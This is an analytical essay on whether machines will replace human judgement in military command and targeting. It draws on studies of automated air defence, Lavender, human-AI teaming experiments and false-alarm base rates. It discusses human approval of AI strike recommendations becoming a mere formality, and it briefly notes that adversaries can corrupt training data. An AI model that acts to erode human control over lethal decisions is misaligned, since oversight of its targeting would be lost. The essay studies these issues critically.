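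C-RAM, short for Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar, puts the same gun on land to protect bases. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* traces it to a US Army request in 2004. As Army Recognition's *Centurion C-RAM* explains, separate radars detect a mortar round in flight and track it. Software predicts where the round will land, and an alarm warns people on the base. The gun's own tracking radar takes over only if the round is heading for the protected area, and the gun can then fire. Raytheon's slides describe both an autonomous setting and one with a human in the loop, and the commander chooses between them.

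In the autonomous setting, the human decision is whether to switch the gun on. In European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion* (2019), Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI said that such weapons had existed for decades, mostly to stop projectiles aimed at ships, vehicles and bases, and that people supervise them. They suit automation because an object flying at a ship at twice the speed of sound is very rarely harmless, so its speed and course are nearly enough to identify it. The two jets that the Gettysburg fired on were harder to identify.

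The argument extends from gun crews to generals only if whole battles speed up too. According to Common Dreams' *Robot Generals* (2020), an opinion article, American strategists expect them to, so that fighting that once took days or weeks might take hours or even minutes. Planners would then be as short of time as a gun crew. But much of a campaign's time is spent moving troops, fuel and ammunition, and faster decisions do not make them travel faster.

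### More data than a staff can read

Commander Vincent van Joolen (2000), in *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on the Battlefields of 2020*, written at the US Army War College, argued that a "deluge of bits" would overwhelm headquarters as the range of enemy weapons grew. Doubling that range quadruples the area a force has to watch. More sensors then send more reports, which go stale in minutes or seconds on a fast battlefield. He concluded that machines might have to do all the processing and analysis, and eventually make tactical and operational decisions as well.

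According to SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), the United States reportedly used software to search the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan for couriers carrying al-Qaeda's messages. An analyst who spent one minute on each person would need about 460 working years. SIPRI also found that most surveillance drones could not interpret what they filmed, so human analysts had to watch all of it.

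Machines have an advantage in reading and sorting that no staff could match by hiring more people. It is less clear whether that advantage extends to judgement, but sorting and judgement are hard to separate, because software that passes on one report in a thousand determines most of what the commander will know. Van Joolen's example of overload, USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, fits his argument badly, because he describes the data that the crew misread as "relatively finite". People who misread a small amount of data do not lack processing power, so their mistake is better evidence for a different argument, about how people judge under pressure.

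### How well people judge in war

The American research organisation CNA (2018) reported that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces in Afghanistan. In an area with daily attacks, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. Just after a firefight, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter. These cases show that having a human decide when to fire is a weak safeguard, but they do not provide an error rate, and no machine was tested on the same decisions.

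Gerras and Hill, two professors at the Army War College, make the broader argument in *Meat Versus Machines*, an essay disputing the belief that human intuition will always have an edge over software. Some people believe this because they think humans have spiritual access to truth, a claim the essay sets aside because no test could refute it. Others trust gut feelings that evolution shaped. Gerras and Hill reply that these feelings suited a world of scarce food and physical danger, and that many generals have followed them to disaster.

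The psychologist Gary Klein found that experienced firefighters and nurses use intuition to match a situation to one they remember, try out in their heads the plan that worked then, and are often right within moments. Paul Meehl, another psychologist, found that clinicians' predictions about patients were no better than those of crude statistical formulas, and often worse. Daniel Kahneman explained the difference by arguing that intuition becomes reliable when the surroundings are regular, practice is frequent and feedback is quick and clear. War rarely meets any of these conditions. Officers may also die from bad mistakes before they can learn from them, whereas a program can go on to learn from its errors.

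But a program needs much the same conditions. Meehl's formulas worked because researchers had records of many past patients and knew what had become of them. Such records can exist for air defence, but not for the decisions of a war cabinet. Gerras and Hill answer that newer AI systems can learn a task from a few examples, or none. The systems can do this for many tasks by drawing on what they learned from vast amounts of other material, but someone would still have to show that this learning carries over to a particular war. Gerras and Hill ask only that armed forces test the supposed human advantage instead of assuming it, and they give good reason to do so.

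### An enemy who automates

Competition could push militaries to automate command even if machines judged worse than people. Suppose one side requires an officer to approve every strike, which takes five minutes, while the other side's software decides in one. The faster side can act five times for each action by its opponent. Even if both sides preferred to leave decisions to people, each would have a reason to automate because it could not be sure that the other would hold back. Gerras and Hill add that rivals with "very different views of the world" may be more willing to imagine machines in command. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, an article from Marine Corps University, describes how this might end in a "hyperwar" in which human decisions have almost disappeared from the OODA loop.

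Whether software outperforms a human commander depends partly on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose the officer in the example is right 95 per cent of the time and the software 80 per cent. In five minutes the officer makes one decision and the software makes five, on average four right and one wrong. If a wrong decision does *c* times as much harm as a right one does good, the software scores 4 − *c* and the officer 0.95 − 0.05*c*, so the software is ahead as long as *c* is below about 3.2. Wasting shells on a decoy is well below that threshold, so automating a gun against decoys and missiles makes sense even if it errs often. Shooting down one's own aircraft, or starting a war over a false alarm, is far above it. The pressure to automate is therefore strong where seconds matter and errors do little harm, and much weaker in strategy, where a government usually loses little by thinking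 for another hour.

### People inside a machine-speed system

Armed forces hope to avoid choosing between people and machines by giving commanders AI while leaving the important decisions to them. They reason that each can do things the other cannot, so the two together will outperform either alone. In a second essay, *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras doubt this conclusion even if people do have abilities that machines lack, because a person who decides well at a desk may decide badly when a fast system sets the pace. The title comes from a television comedy in which two women wrap sweets on a conveyor belt that speeds up. When they cannot keep up, they hide the sweets in their clothes and mouths, and the supervisor, seeing none unwrapped, orders the belt to go faster.

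If software recommends a strike every 10 seconds and an officer needs 20 seconds to check each one, a backlog of 180 recommendations will form in an hour, and the last of them will wait another hour. By then the target may have moved. Drones waiting for an answer may circle or act on old orders, and the delay will hold up other decisions. Hill and Gerras think that officers in this position will rarely find help, since everyone else is overloaded too, and that military culture discourages giving up, so they will improvise.

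A military can bundle decisions, so that an officer approves a package of thirty strikes instead of checking each one, and knows little about any of them. The officer is still formally in the loop but in practice now supervises from outside it.

Officers may also defer to the machine. One user of Lavender, the software that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza, described having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

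Officers may also change the software's settings without permission. They can mark urgent decisions as routine, extend deadlines, ask for summaries instead of details, or let the software handle more cases by itself. Each change clears some of the queue but removes something the designers were relying on. Hill and Gerras draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are normal in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. An officer who extends one deadline may not know which other unit was counting on the answer.

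The essay describes a plausible chain of behaviour, but its evidence is mostly a comedy scene and the words of two Lavender users. In Gaza, people did defer to the machine, as Hill and Gerras would expect, but speed alone did not force them to. The targets were not missiles in flight, and the army could have slowed the queue or added reviewers. If approval has become a formality, removing it produces the same decisions sooner, but the essay does not measure whether the software makes good ones. Hill and Gerras call lethal machines that act without human intervention "probably inevitable" and say they take no pleasure in the conclusion. They add that a machine designed to weigh the danger to people might choose more humanely than a person using one designed only to advise.

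### Van Joolen's dates

Van Joolen asked what kind of machine an officer in 2000 should plan for in 2020. He thought computers had already matched the brain's memory, which he estimated at 20 billion bits, or 2.5 gigabytes. A home computer's disk held 40 gigabytes at the time. Moravec's estimate of the brain's memory was 40,000 times as large as Van Joolen's.

Van Joolen gave two estimates of the brain's processing speed, both from Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI. One is 10¹⁴ bits a second, extrapolated from the retina as Moravec's estimate was. The other, based on an electron microscope image, is 10¹⁹ bits a second, a hundred thousand times as fast. He then assumed that computer speed doubles every year, starting from Deep Blue, which he rated at 1,000 gigahertz (10¹² hertz) in 1998, and a one-gigahertz personal computer in 2000.

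For a supercomputer to reach the lower figure, speed has to grow by

10¹⁴ ÷ 10¹² = 100 times,

and 100 is about 2 multiplied by itself 6.6 times. Starting from 1998, that gives the second half of 2004, which van Joolen rounded up to 2005. His other dates follow in the same way. The last column of the table counts one floating-point operation as one of his bits.

| Computer and brain figure | Doublings needed | Date | What happened |
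|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer, 10¹⁴ | 6.6 | 2005 | IBM's BlueGene/L passed 10¹⁴ in 2005 |
| Personal computer, 10¹⁴ | 16.6 | 2017 | A $2,000 graphics card reached 10¹⁴ in 2025 |
| Supercomputer, 10¹⁹ | 23.3 | 2022 | The fastest, Frontier, reached 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Personal computer, 10¹⁹ | 33.2 | 2034 | Not yet due |

Van Joolen's first date was exactly right, his second was eight years too early, and his third prediction was too high by a factor of nine. Yearly doubling was too optimistic, and the error grew with time. Reaching the 2005 milestone also had none of the consequences he was interested in, because BlueGene/L went to a nuclear weapons laboratory to do physics.

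The comparison in the table is generous, because van Joolen's units are inconsistent. He wrote that a bit per second "can be equated to about one hertz". A hertz is one tick of a processor's clock, and a personal computer of 2000 could work on 32 bits in one tick. Counting all 32 bits would multiply the starting speed by 32 and make both dates for personal computers five years earlier, about 2012 and 2029. If hertz means clock speed, personal computers would never reach the required speeds, since desktop processors still run at only five or six gigahertz. Deep Blue's 1,000 gigahertz cannot be a clock speed, because the fastest chips of 1998 ran below one gigahertz. The calculation makes sense only if "bits" and "hertz" both stand for instructions, which is what Moravec had counted.

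### The battlefield of 2020

Van Joolen used the higher estimate of the brain's power to describe the machines of 2020. By that estimate, a supercomputer would have about half the power of a brain and a personal computer one ten-thousandth. He therefore expected machines to have less general intelligence than people but to be far better at a few tasks. By the lower estimate, the same personal computer would have ten times the power of a brain.

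Van Joolen thought leaders would rely on supercomputers for early warning. The machines would also recommend courses of action and might predict the indirect effects of strategic decisions. In a fierce fight, a commander could switch the computer to "a battle automatic mode", in which it would call in fire from scattered units on its own. Groups of under ten to more than a thousand small robots, the size of birds, rodents or fish, would go in before any people. A cleverer robot would guide each group and carry on if it lost contact with headquarters. As proof that this was coming, he pointed to the Phalanx gun. But the Phalanx deals only with objects rushing towards its own ship, while a computer that calls in fire across a battlefield has to track who is where, including troops on its own side.

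SIPRI's survey describes the state of the technology in October 2017, three years before the deadline. Machines could already provide some early warning. Israel's Iron Dome predicted where an incoming rocket would land and could advise against intercepting one that threatened nothing important. But no deployed system could produce an advanced analysis of a situation, such as spotting suspicious behaviour on a battlefield. The best vision software could recognise that a person was running but not why. A sensor on the ScanEagle drone could only tell water from everything else.

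Software that recommends courses of action came late. Iron Dome's advice about a single rocket was a very small example, and the US Air Force tested software that drafts larger plans some years after 2020.

Air defence systems had an automatic mode long before van Joolen wrote. In an account published by CNAS (2017), a Washington research institute, a psychologist who first worked with the Patriot missile system in the late 1970s describes both its automatic mode and its semi-automatic mode, which keeps an operator in the loop. The mode that van Joolen imagined, which would direct many units at once, was not in service. SIPRI found that machines that coordinate to reach a common goal were still in development or demonstration. In one demonstration in 2016, three American fighters released 103 small drones that flew as a swarm. In another, 13 robotic boats surrounded a vessel, supervised by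 one operator. SIPRI warned that these demonstrations did not show how such groups would cope with an enemy who jams or deceives them.

Van Joolen did better on civilian technology. He foresaw computers that people could talk to and telephones that translate speech, and both were common by 2020. But he also expected a personal computer's memory to exceed 20,000 terabytes, while a typical computer in 2020 held about one terabyte.

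### Too many weapons to direct

A year later Adams (2001), a retired US Army officer, drew a more drastic conclusion. *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* described warfare as leaving "human space", the world that people can perceive with their senses. Radar had begun this shift by letting crews fire at green shapes on a screen. Adams expected future weapons to be so fast, small and numerous that people could no longer direct them. Their number alone would be a problem, because an operator who spends ten seconds on each of a thousand drones needs nearly three hours to cover them all.

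The American Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted that technology could equip the warrior but not replace him. Adams disagreed, in a passage that Aviation Week printed and a forum user, I. M. Esperto (2001), reposted. He said the difference between a machine that helps with an attack decision and one that makes it "is a matter of programming". He is right in one sense, because an engineer can delete the step that waits for approval, and on C-RAM a commander only has to choose another setting. But removing that step does not improve the machine's judgement, and if people had been catching its mistakes, those mistakes now go through.

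Adams saw a sign of the change in two goals that a Senate committee set in 2000. The committee wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to be uncrewed within ten years, and a third of ground combat vehicles within fifteen. The United States missed both goals by a wide margin. People still flew every American bomber in 2010 and still crewed the Army's tanks in 2015. Adams also predicted molecular computers the size of a grain of salt with the power of a hundred personal computers. A phone chip now has that much power, but it is about a centimetre across.

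### The weakest component, and the problem of testing

The U.S. Air Force's *Report on Technology Horizons* (2010) came from the office of its chief scientist, Werner Dahm, after a nine-month study of where to spend research money. It describes itself as "neither a prediction of the future nor a forecast", but states that by 2030 people "will have become the weakest component in a wide array of systems", because they cannot keep up with the data and decision speeds that technology brings. The study recommends more autonomous systems, partly to save on staff costs, and better connections between people and machines. It also discusses drugs, implants and genetic changes to improve memory and alertness. Dahm did not propose removing people. The date is still three years off. The Phalanx shows that people were already too slow for some systems in 1980, so the claim is interesting only if "a wide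 array" comes to include planning and command.

Its warning about testing still holds. Engineers usually certify a system by verification and validation, which means checking that it meets its specification and does what its users need. But they can test only a tiny fraction of the situations a highly autonomous system might meet. Even a simple program with 100 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take some 40 trillion years. Dahm's office concluded that the Air Force could build such systems but could not certify them, except for fairly trivial uses, and that a solution might take "a decade or more". It feared that enemies willing to skip certification would field them first.

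The decade ended in 2020 without a solution. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that formal methods and simulations can still only partly assess AI systems. Human Rights Watch is an advocate in this debate and called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in *Losing Humanity* (2012), but on this point it agrees with the Air Force's own scientists. *Technology Horizons* had assumed that the lack of certification would hold such systems back, at least in the United States. Human Rights Watch reports, however, that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, so that testing takes place on the battlefield, and that they are planning attacks at a speed and scale that can make precautions for civilians impossible.

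## The case that people will still be needed for judgement

People who expect commanders to remain necessary seldom deny that machines react faster and read more. They argue that military decisions also require something that machines cannot or should not supply. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay have made this argument most fully, and they predict that better machines will make people more important in war.

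### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means using the information one has to fill in what is missing, about the present as well as the future, so software that labels a blurred shape as a tank is predicting. Judgement means deciding what each possible outcome is worth. They match the four parts, in order, to the steps of the OODA loop, which are observe, orient, decide and act. Machines took over much of the acting in the industrial age, and digital sensors later took over much of the observing. Machines are now taking over orienting, while deciding stays with people.

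Goldfarb and Lindsay use economics to argue that judgement will become more valuable. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter, because they use the two together. Machine learning makes prediction easier, so armed forces will make far more predictions, and each is useless until someone has decided how much the possible outcomes matter. Goldfarb and Lindsay add that earlier machines had a similar effect. Guided weapons let a smaller force hit exact targets, but directing them required larger headquarters.

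A decision about trucks shows how this works. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, model a choice between a safe action, which pays the same whatever the truth is, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the truth. Let holding fire be the safe action, worth 0. Destroying a truck that carries a rocket launcher is worth 1, and destroying a civilian truck costs *c*. If the chance that a truck carries a launcher is *p*, a strike is worth

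*p* − *c*(1 − *p*),

which is above zero when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). An officer who sets *c* at 1 will strike when the chance exceeds 50 per cent. An officer who sets it at 9 needs more than 90 per cent.

Suppose 100 trucks use a road and 10 of them carry launchers. Without better information, every truck has a 10 per cent chance of carrying one, so both officers hold fire despite their disagreement about civilian deaths. Then software picks out ten trucks, of which eight carry launchers. The first officer strikes all ten and scores 8 − 2 = 6. The same strikes would score 8 − 18 = −10 by the second officer's values, so that officer holds fire. With the better prediction, the decision to strike depends on the choice of *c*.

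But if the software improves until it never errs, both officers will strike the same ten trucks and *c* will stop mattering. Other judgements would remain, such as whether to hit a launcher parked beside a clinic. A headquarters can also choose *c* in advance. It could set *c* at 9 and let the software fire whenever its estimate is above 90 per cent, with no officer at the road. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that when people can specify their judgement beforehand, one act of judgement can govern many cases. Their argument therefore depends on war producing too many odd situations for anyone to list. In a fuller version of the economic model, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb found that prediction and judgement are complements only "as long as judgment is not too difficult", and that in complex settings much depends on whether better prediction allows automation.

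Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military work by how much data there is and how hard the judgement is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines have the advantage: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: mistaken targets |
| **Difficult judgement** | People work with machines: intelligence, planning | People have the advantage: strategy, command |

The Phalanx gun belongs in the top left because its targets are easy to identify and the crew wants all of them shot down. This scheme produces the order that van Joolen and others expected, with strategy last, and explains it better than Moravec's argument about hardware does.

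Needing people for judgement does not mean that armies will need more people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, a targeting program that grew out of Project Maven, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The older cell had needed more than 2,000 people and the corps used 20, though each of the 20 may exercise more judgement than before.

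With enough records of a commander's choices, software might also learn judgement by predicting the next one, but it would copy the commander's values, whether or not they were good. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article from Marine Corps University, describes the "body count" that Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, used to measure progress in Vietnam. Data on enemy dead were plentiful but a poor guide to who was winning, so a program told to maximise the count would have pursued the wrong goal more efficiently.

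### Johnson on orientation

James Johnson, a political scientist at the University of Aberdeen, goes further in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), denying that machines can reliably even help people understand a strategic situation. He relies on Boyd's full version of the loop, in which orientation is both a stage between observing and deciding and the background of culture, experience and unfolding events that shapes what people notice, which choices occur to them and how they act. For example, an officer who knows that a religious festival starts tomorrow may think a line of trucks is carrying pilgrims, while another officer thinks it is a supply convoy.

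Johnson says that machine learning works by extending patterns from past cases, while people can also reason to the best explanation of something they have never seen before and notice when they do not understand it. He thinks war requires these abilities because the opponent reacts. He also doubts that armed forces can avoid the problem by confining machines to tactics, since a tactical mistake can have strategic consequences.

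Goldfarb and Lindsay think machines are taking over the orientation step of the loop, while Johnson thinks machines lack the ability to orient. They disagree partly over what the word covers, because recognising a truck is a smaller task than understanding what its presence means. But Johnson's claim about the larger task has weakened since 2022. He wrote of "linear algorithms trained on static datasets", whereas neural networks are not linear, and language models now routinely generate possible explanations for situations that nobody has described to them before. Language models lack information about what a patrol heard in a village that morning unless someone enters it, but a general at headquarters also has to be told.

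Johnson also does not compare people with machines on any task. He concedes that human decisions in war are "far from perfect" and claims only that experience, culture and emotion give people "a sporting chance" of clear judgement. These can also mislead people. The Gettysburg's crew had recent experience of Houthi missiles when it mistook an American jet for one.

His argument is strongest when he asks which interests a country should sacrifice its soldiers for, and when it should seek peace instead of escalating. More context would help a leader foresee the results of each answer, but would not settle which results to prefer.

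### Few wars, and enemies who adapt

Lindsay argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that commercial AI works well because companies have plentiful data, many chances to train and laws that restrain the people they deal with. Wars, however, are rare and confusing, and the other side is trying to make the system fail. Johnson points to the extreme case of nuclear war, where developers would have to train a program on simulations of how adversaries might behave.

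A perfect record is weaker evidence of reliability when it covers fewer cases. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. A system that has identified 3,000 aircraft correctly therefore probably has an error rate below 0.1 per cent. The rate could still be 10 per cent for one that has judged 30 wars correctly, even assuming that the next war resembles those 30.

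An enemy has good reason to make a battle differ from what a machine was designed to handle. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. Parnas argued that its software would depend on assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys, and that the Soviet Union could change some of their characteristics on the day of battle. Armed forces usually deal with such surprises by repairing the software, and Parnas described programmers travelling to Navy ships by helicopter to make repairs. A nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

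Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that once a machine becomes good at solving a problem, a clever adversary will change the problem. The adversary may corrupt the training data, or stop fighting the machine and try to divide the alliance that owns it. Similarly, people have beaten game-playing programs much stronger than themselves by using odd tactics.

Wars are rare, but some decisions within them are common. A long war includes thousands of artillery duels and drone flights, and each side can retrain its software as the other adapts. The scarcity of wars is therefore a stronger argument that people will still be needed as strategists than as gunners.

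Scarce data is a problem for people too. No living general has fought a nuclear war, so officers must rely on exercises, history and other kinds of experience. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) describes tests of about 2,000 national security officials. The officials were significantly more overconfident than volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, and about as overconfident as members of the public who took the same surveys online. Most security agencies do not collect the data that would let officials find and correct this bias. The tests did not include machines, so they do not show that a machine would do better, but they give reason to doubt that experience makes up for missing data.

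### What language models change

When Goldfarb and Lindsay first made their case, most military AI learned one task from labelled examples. Gerras and Hill pointed out that the general-purpose language models of 2025 and 2026 need few such examples. The text these models learn from includes military history, doctrine and memoirs, and they can draft a plan for a war that has never happened. The simplest form of the data argument, that a machine without past cases can produce nothing useful, is therefore out of date.

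It remains hard to tell whether a model's plan is good. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the Army War College, contrasts models that produce plans with a classifier that identifies enemy vehicles. Operators can in principle check whether the classifier identified a vehicle correctly and retrain the classifier if it didn't, but a plan doesn't come with a known right answer to check it against. A thousand books of military history don't amount to a thousand trials, because many describe the same few wars and were written by people who knew how those wars ended. An enemy can also use a similar model to predict which actions the plan is likely to anticipate, then do something else.

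When Lindsay wrote in 2023, he had seen the early chatbots and quoted ChatGPT on the military uses of AI, but he still held that success in commerce was a poor guide to success in combat. In 2026 he told a podcast that decision-support systems are "where the real action is", according to Georgia Tech's *Jon Lindsay on NPR's Short Wave Podcast* (2026). He meant intelligence analysis, administration and the work that goes into planning operations, where his and Goldfarb's table suggests machines will be useful.

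A fair way to test the data argument would be to give a model and experienced officers the same daily reports on a crisis that began after the model's training ended, then score their forecasts against what happened. Such a test could show that machines predict the course of a war better than people do, but not which outcome a country should want.

### A skill or an authority

In the military debate, "judgement" covers both knowledge of what an action will do and the right to decide whether to take it. A surgeon may know far better than a patient what an operation will do, but the patient decides whether to have it. The patient has that right because the body is theirs, even though they have no special skill at making the decision.

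Deciding whether to strike the launcher beside the clinic takes both a prediction and a value judgement. A machine may eventually predict better than any officer whether a strike would turn the town against the army. But how much the town's goodwill is worth compared with a launcher is a choice for whoever must answer for the war. Goldfarb and Lindsay place that choice in the rules of engagement, which they describe as matters of political preference and moral value "where AI is of little help".

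Judgement can mean a skill or the authority to decide. The skill can be tested, and machines may pass. But no test score can show that people should give up the authority, just as patients who know little about medicine keep the right to decide about their own treatment. This argument is about who ought to decide, so it doesn't guarantee that people will. Governments can still hand military decisions to software, and competition may push them to.

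People also need some skill to use their authority. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing "elements of judgment deeper into the system". In the truck example, an engineer who sets the default alarm level at 80 per cent has in effect chosen *c* = 4, perhaps without knowing it. An officer has to notice that choice before they can overrule it.

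Judgement also depends on practice. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes Cold War commanders who overruled false alerts because they judged from experience that the machine's conclusion made no sense. It warns that automating a task leaves its supervisors with less of that experience. Defense One (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was keeping users of its AI tools mentally sharp, or even monitoring how the tools affected them. A former senior military official told the outlet that about two weeks into any conflict, the prepared targets run low and commanders demand new ones quickly.

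### How cadets and civilians take advice

Psychologists call over-reliance on a machine *automation bias*. The opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust, is *algorithm aversion*. Kahn and colleagues blame algorithm aversion for the Vincennes disaster of 1988. They say the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as an airliner, and the crew overrode it under stress.

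To measure both errors, Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

Each person had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds and then ten test rounds, in which they had 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft were obscured. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, had been through "extensive testing" or was still in training, and was right or wrong.

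In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the matter, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those rounds include some in which the advice was right. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

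The reported rates of algorithm aversion were much higher and almost equal, at 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public, but they are probably inflated. The cadets' rate is a share of 516 rounds. Each of the 236 cadets had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, which would give about 524 easy rounds with advice. The 516 therefore seem to be nearly all of those rounds, and would include ones in which a cadet had already answered correctly and the AI agreed. Since the researchers counted advice as followed only when someone switched answers, these rounds would be counted as aversion. The researchers also caution that people may have kept their first answer because they were confident in it.

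The researchers give no error rates for human advice, only how often people changed their answers. Cadets switched in 6.5 per cent of rounds with an AI adviser and 6.1 per cent with a human one. For the public, the figures were 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. The summary tables show overall switching rates about twice as high, at 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, so the exact rates are less certain than the pattern. But cadets switched more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when it was not (4.6 per cent).

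The result counts against Hill and Gerras's fear that soldiers will inevitably approve whatever a machine proposes. But it is weak evidence about war, because the cadets were students answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, with no queue of strikes to approve. They were also better at the task than the public, scoring 77 per cent in practice against 52, which is barely better than chance. The adjustment for practice scores corrects for part of this difference, but the cadets' training in AI and the three years between the surveys could also have affected the results.

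### Do people and machines do better together?

Armed forces hope that a person working with a machine will do better than either alone. Researchers call this synergy and have tested for it. They also use a lower standard, augmentation, which requires only that the pair do better than the person alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Differences are in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large gain, but worse than the better of the two alone, people or AI, by 0.23.

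The average hides a sharp split. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered the score by 0.54. One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns, using the same kind of participants and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each task:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
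| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, both would be wrong on 12 per cent of the reviews (0.45 × 0.27) and 5 per cent of the birds (0.19 × 0.27). Someone who always knew which of them to believe would therefore score 88 per cent on the reviews and 95 per cent on the birds. The bird-watchers came close to that limit, while the review-readers did worse than if they had accepted every answer from the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people know when to trust themselves if they are good at the task, but not otherwise.

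Newer AI has not removed the shortfall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier study. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters tested the AI alone. In medicine, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, also found that clinicians with a language model did not always do better than the model alone.

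Part of the loss may come from how the experiments were designed. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the first analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which people learned whether their answers had been right. When people received both this feedback and explanations from the AI, people and AI together tended to beat either alone by about 0.3. With explanations but no feedback, they fell short by about 0.3. No experiment deliberately varied the feedback, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. If feedback is the cause, the gain depends on people being able to learn whether they were right, which they can do in air defence but not in a war cabinet.

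These findings weaken the argument that keeping a human in the loop improves accuracy. Human involvement helps most while people are still better than the machine at the task. Once the machine is better, their corrections tend to do harm. The findings do not justify full automation either, because few of the experiments resembled combat and average performance is a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. A supervisor who wrongly overrules a hundred correct identifications may still be worth having if they also stop one false nuclear alarm.

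Dividing the work between people and machines may produce better results than having a person repeat the machine's part. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of the task, though this too is only a correlation. This fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's distinction. If software identifies launchers better than an officer can, the officer will probably lower its accuracy by checking each truck again, but can set *c* without lowering it. Someone must still test whether the software's 80 per cent figure is correct, and test it again after the enemy starts disguising launchers as bread vans.

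## Finding and identifying threats

Picking ten trucks out of a hundred was an easy task for the software because one truck in ten carried a launcher. Real threats are usually a much smaller share of the objects that sensors record, so even when a detector is very good, most of its alarms are false. Whether machines detect threats better than people depends on how often each misses threats and raises false alarms, and on who checks the alarms.

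### Hits and false alarms

A detector's hit rate is the share of real threats that it reports, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that it reports by mistake. Suppose sensors record 100,000 objects in a day, 100 of them threats, and the software has a hit rate of 99 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. It will produce

100 × 0.99 = 99 true alarms, and

99,900 × 0.01 = 999 false ones.

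Only 9 per cent of the alarms are real. A crew that fired at every one would hit ten harmless objects for each threat. The table shows how far the false alarm rate has to fall before an alarm is good evidence by itself.

| False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 10 | 91% |

Engineers can lower the false alarm rate by setting the software to flag an object only on stronger evidence, but it will then miss more threats. Overall accuracy does not show this trade-off. A program that labels everything harmless is correct for 99.9 per cent of these objects but finds none of the threats.

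The first detector is an excellent filter, though. An analyst who spends a minute on each object would need 1,667 hours to check all 100,000, but only about 18 hours to check the 1,098 alarms, and the filter misses only one threat. Software can therefore be very useful for selecting what people should examine, even if it would be disastrous as a trigger.

### Why people miss things

During the Second World War the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that jumped once a second around a blank clock face and report its rare double jumps. Although the task did not become harder, they missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second, and did no better for the rest of the two-hour watch.

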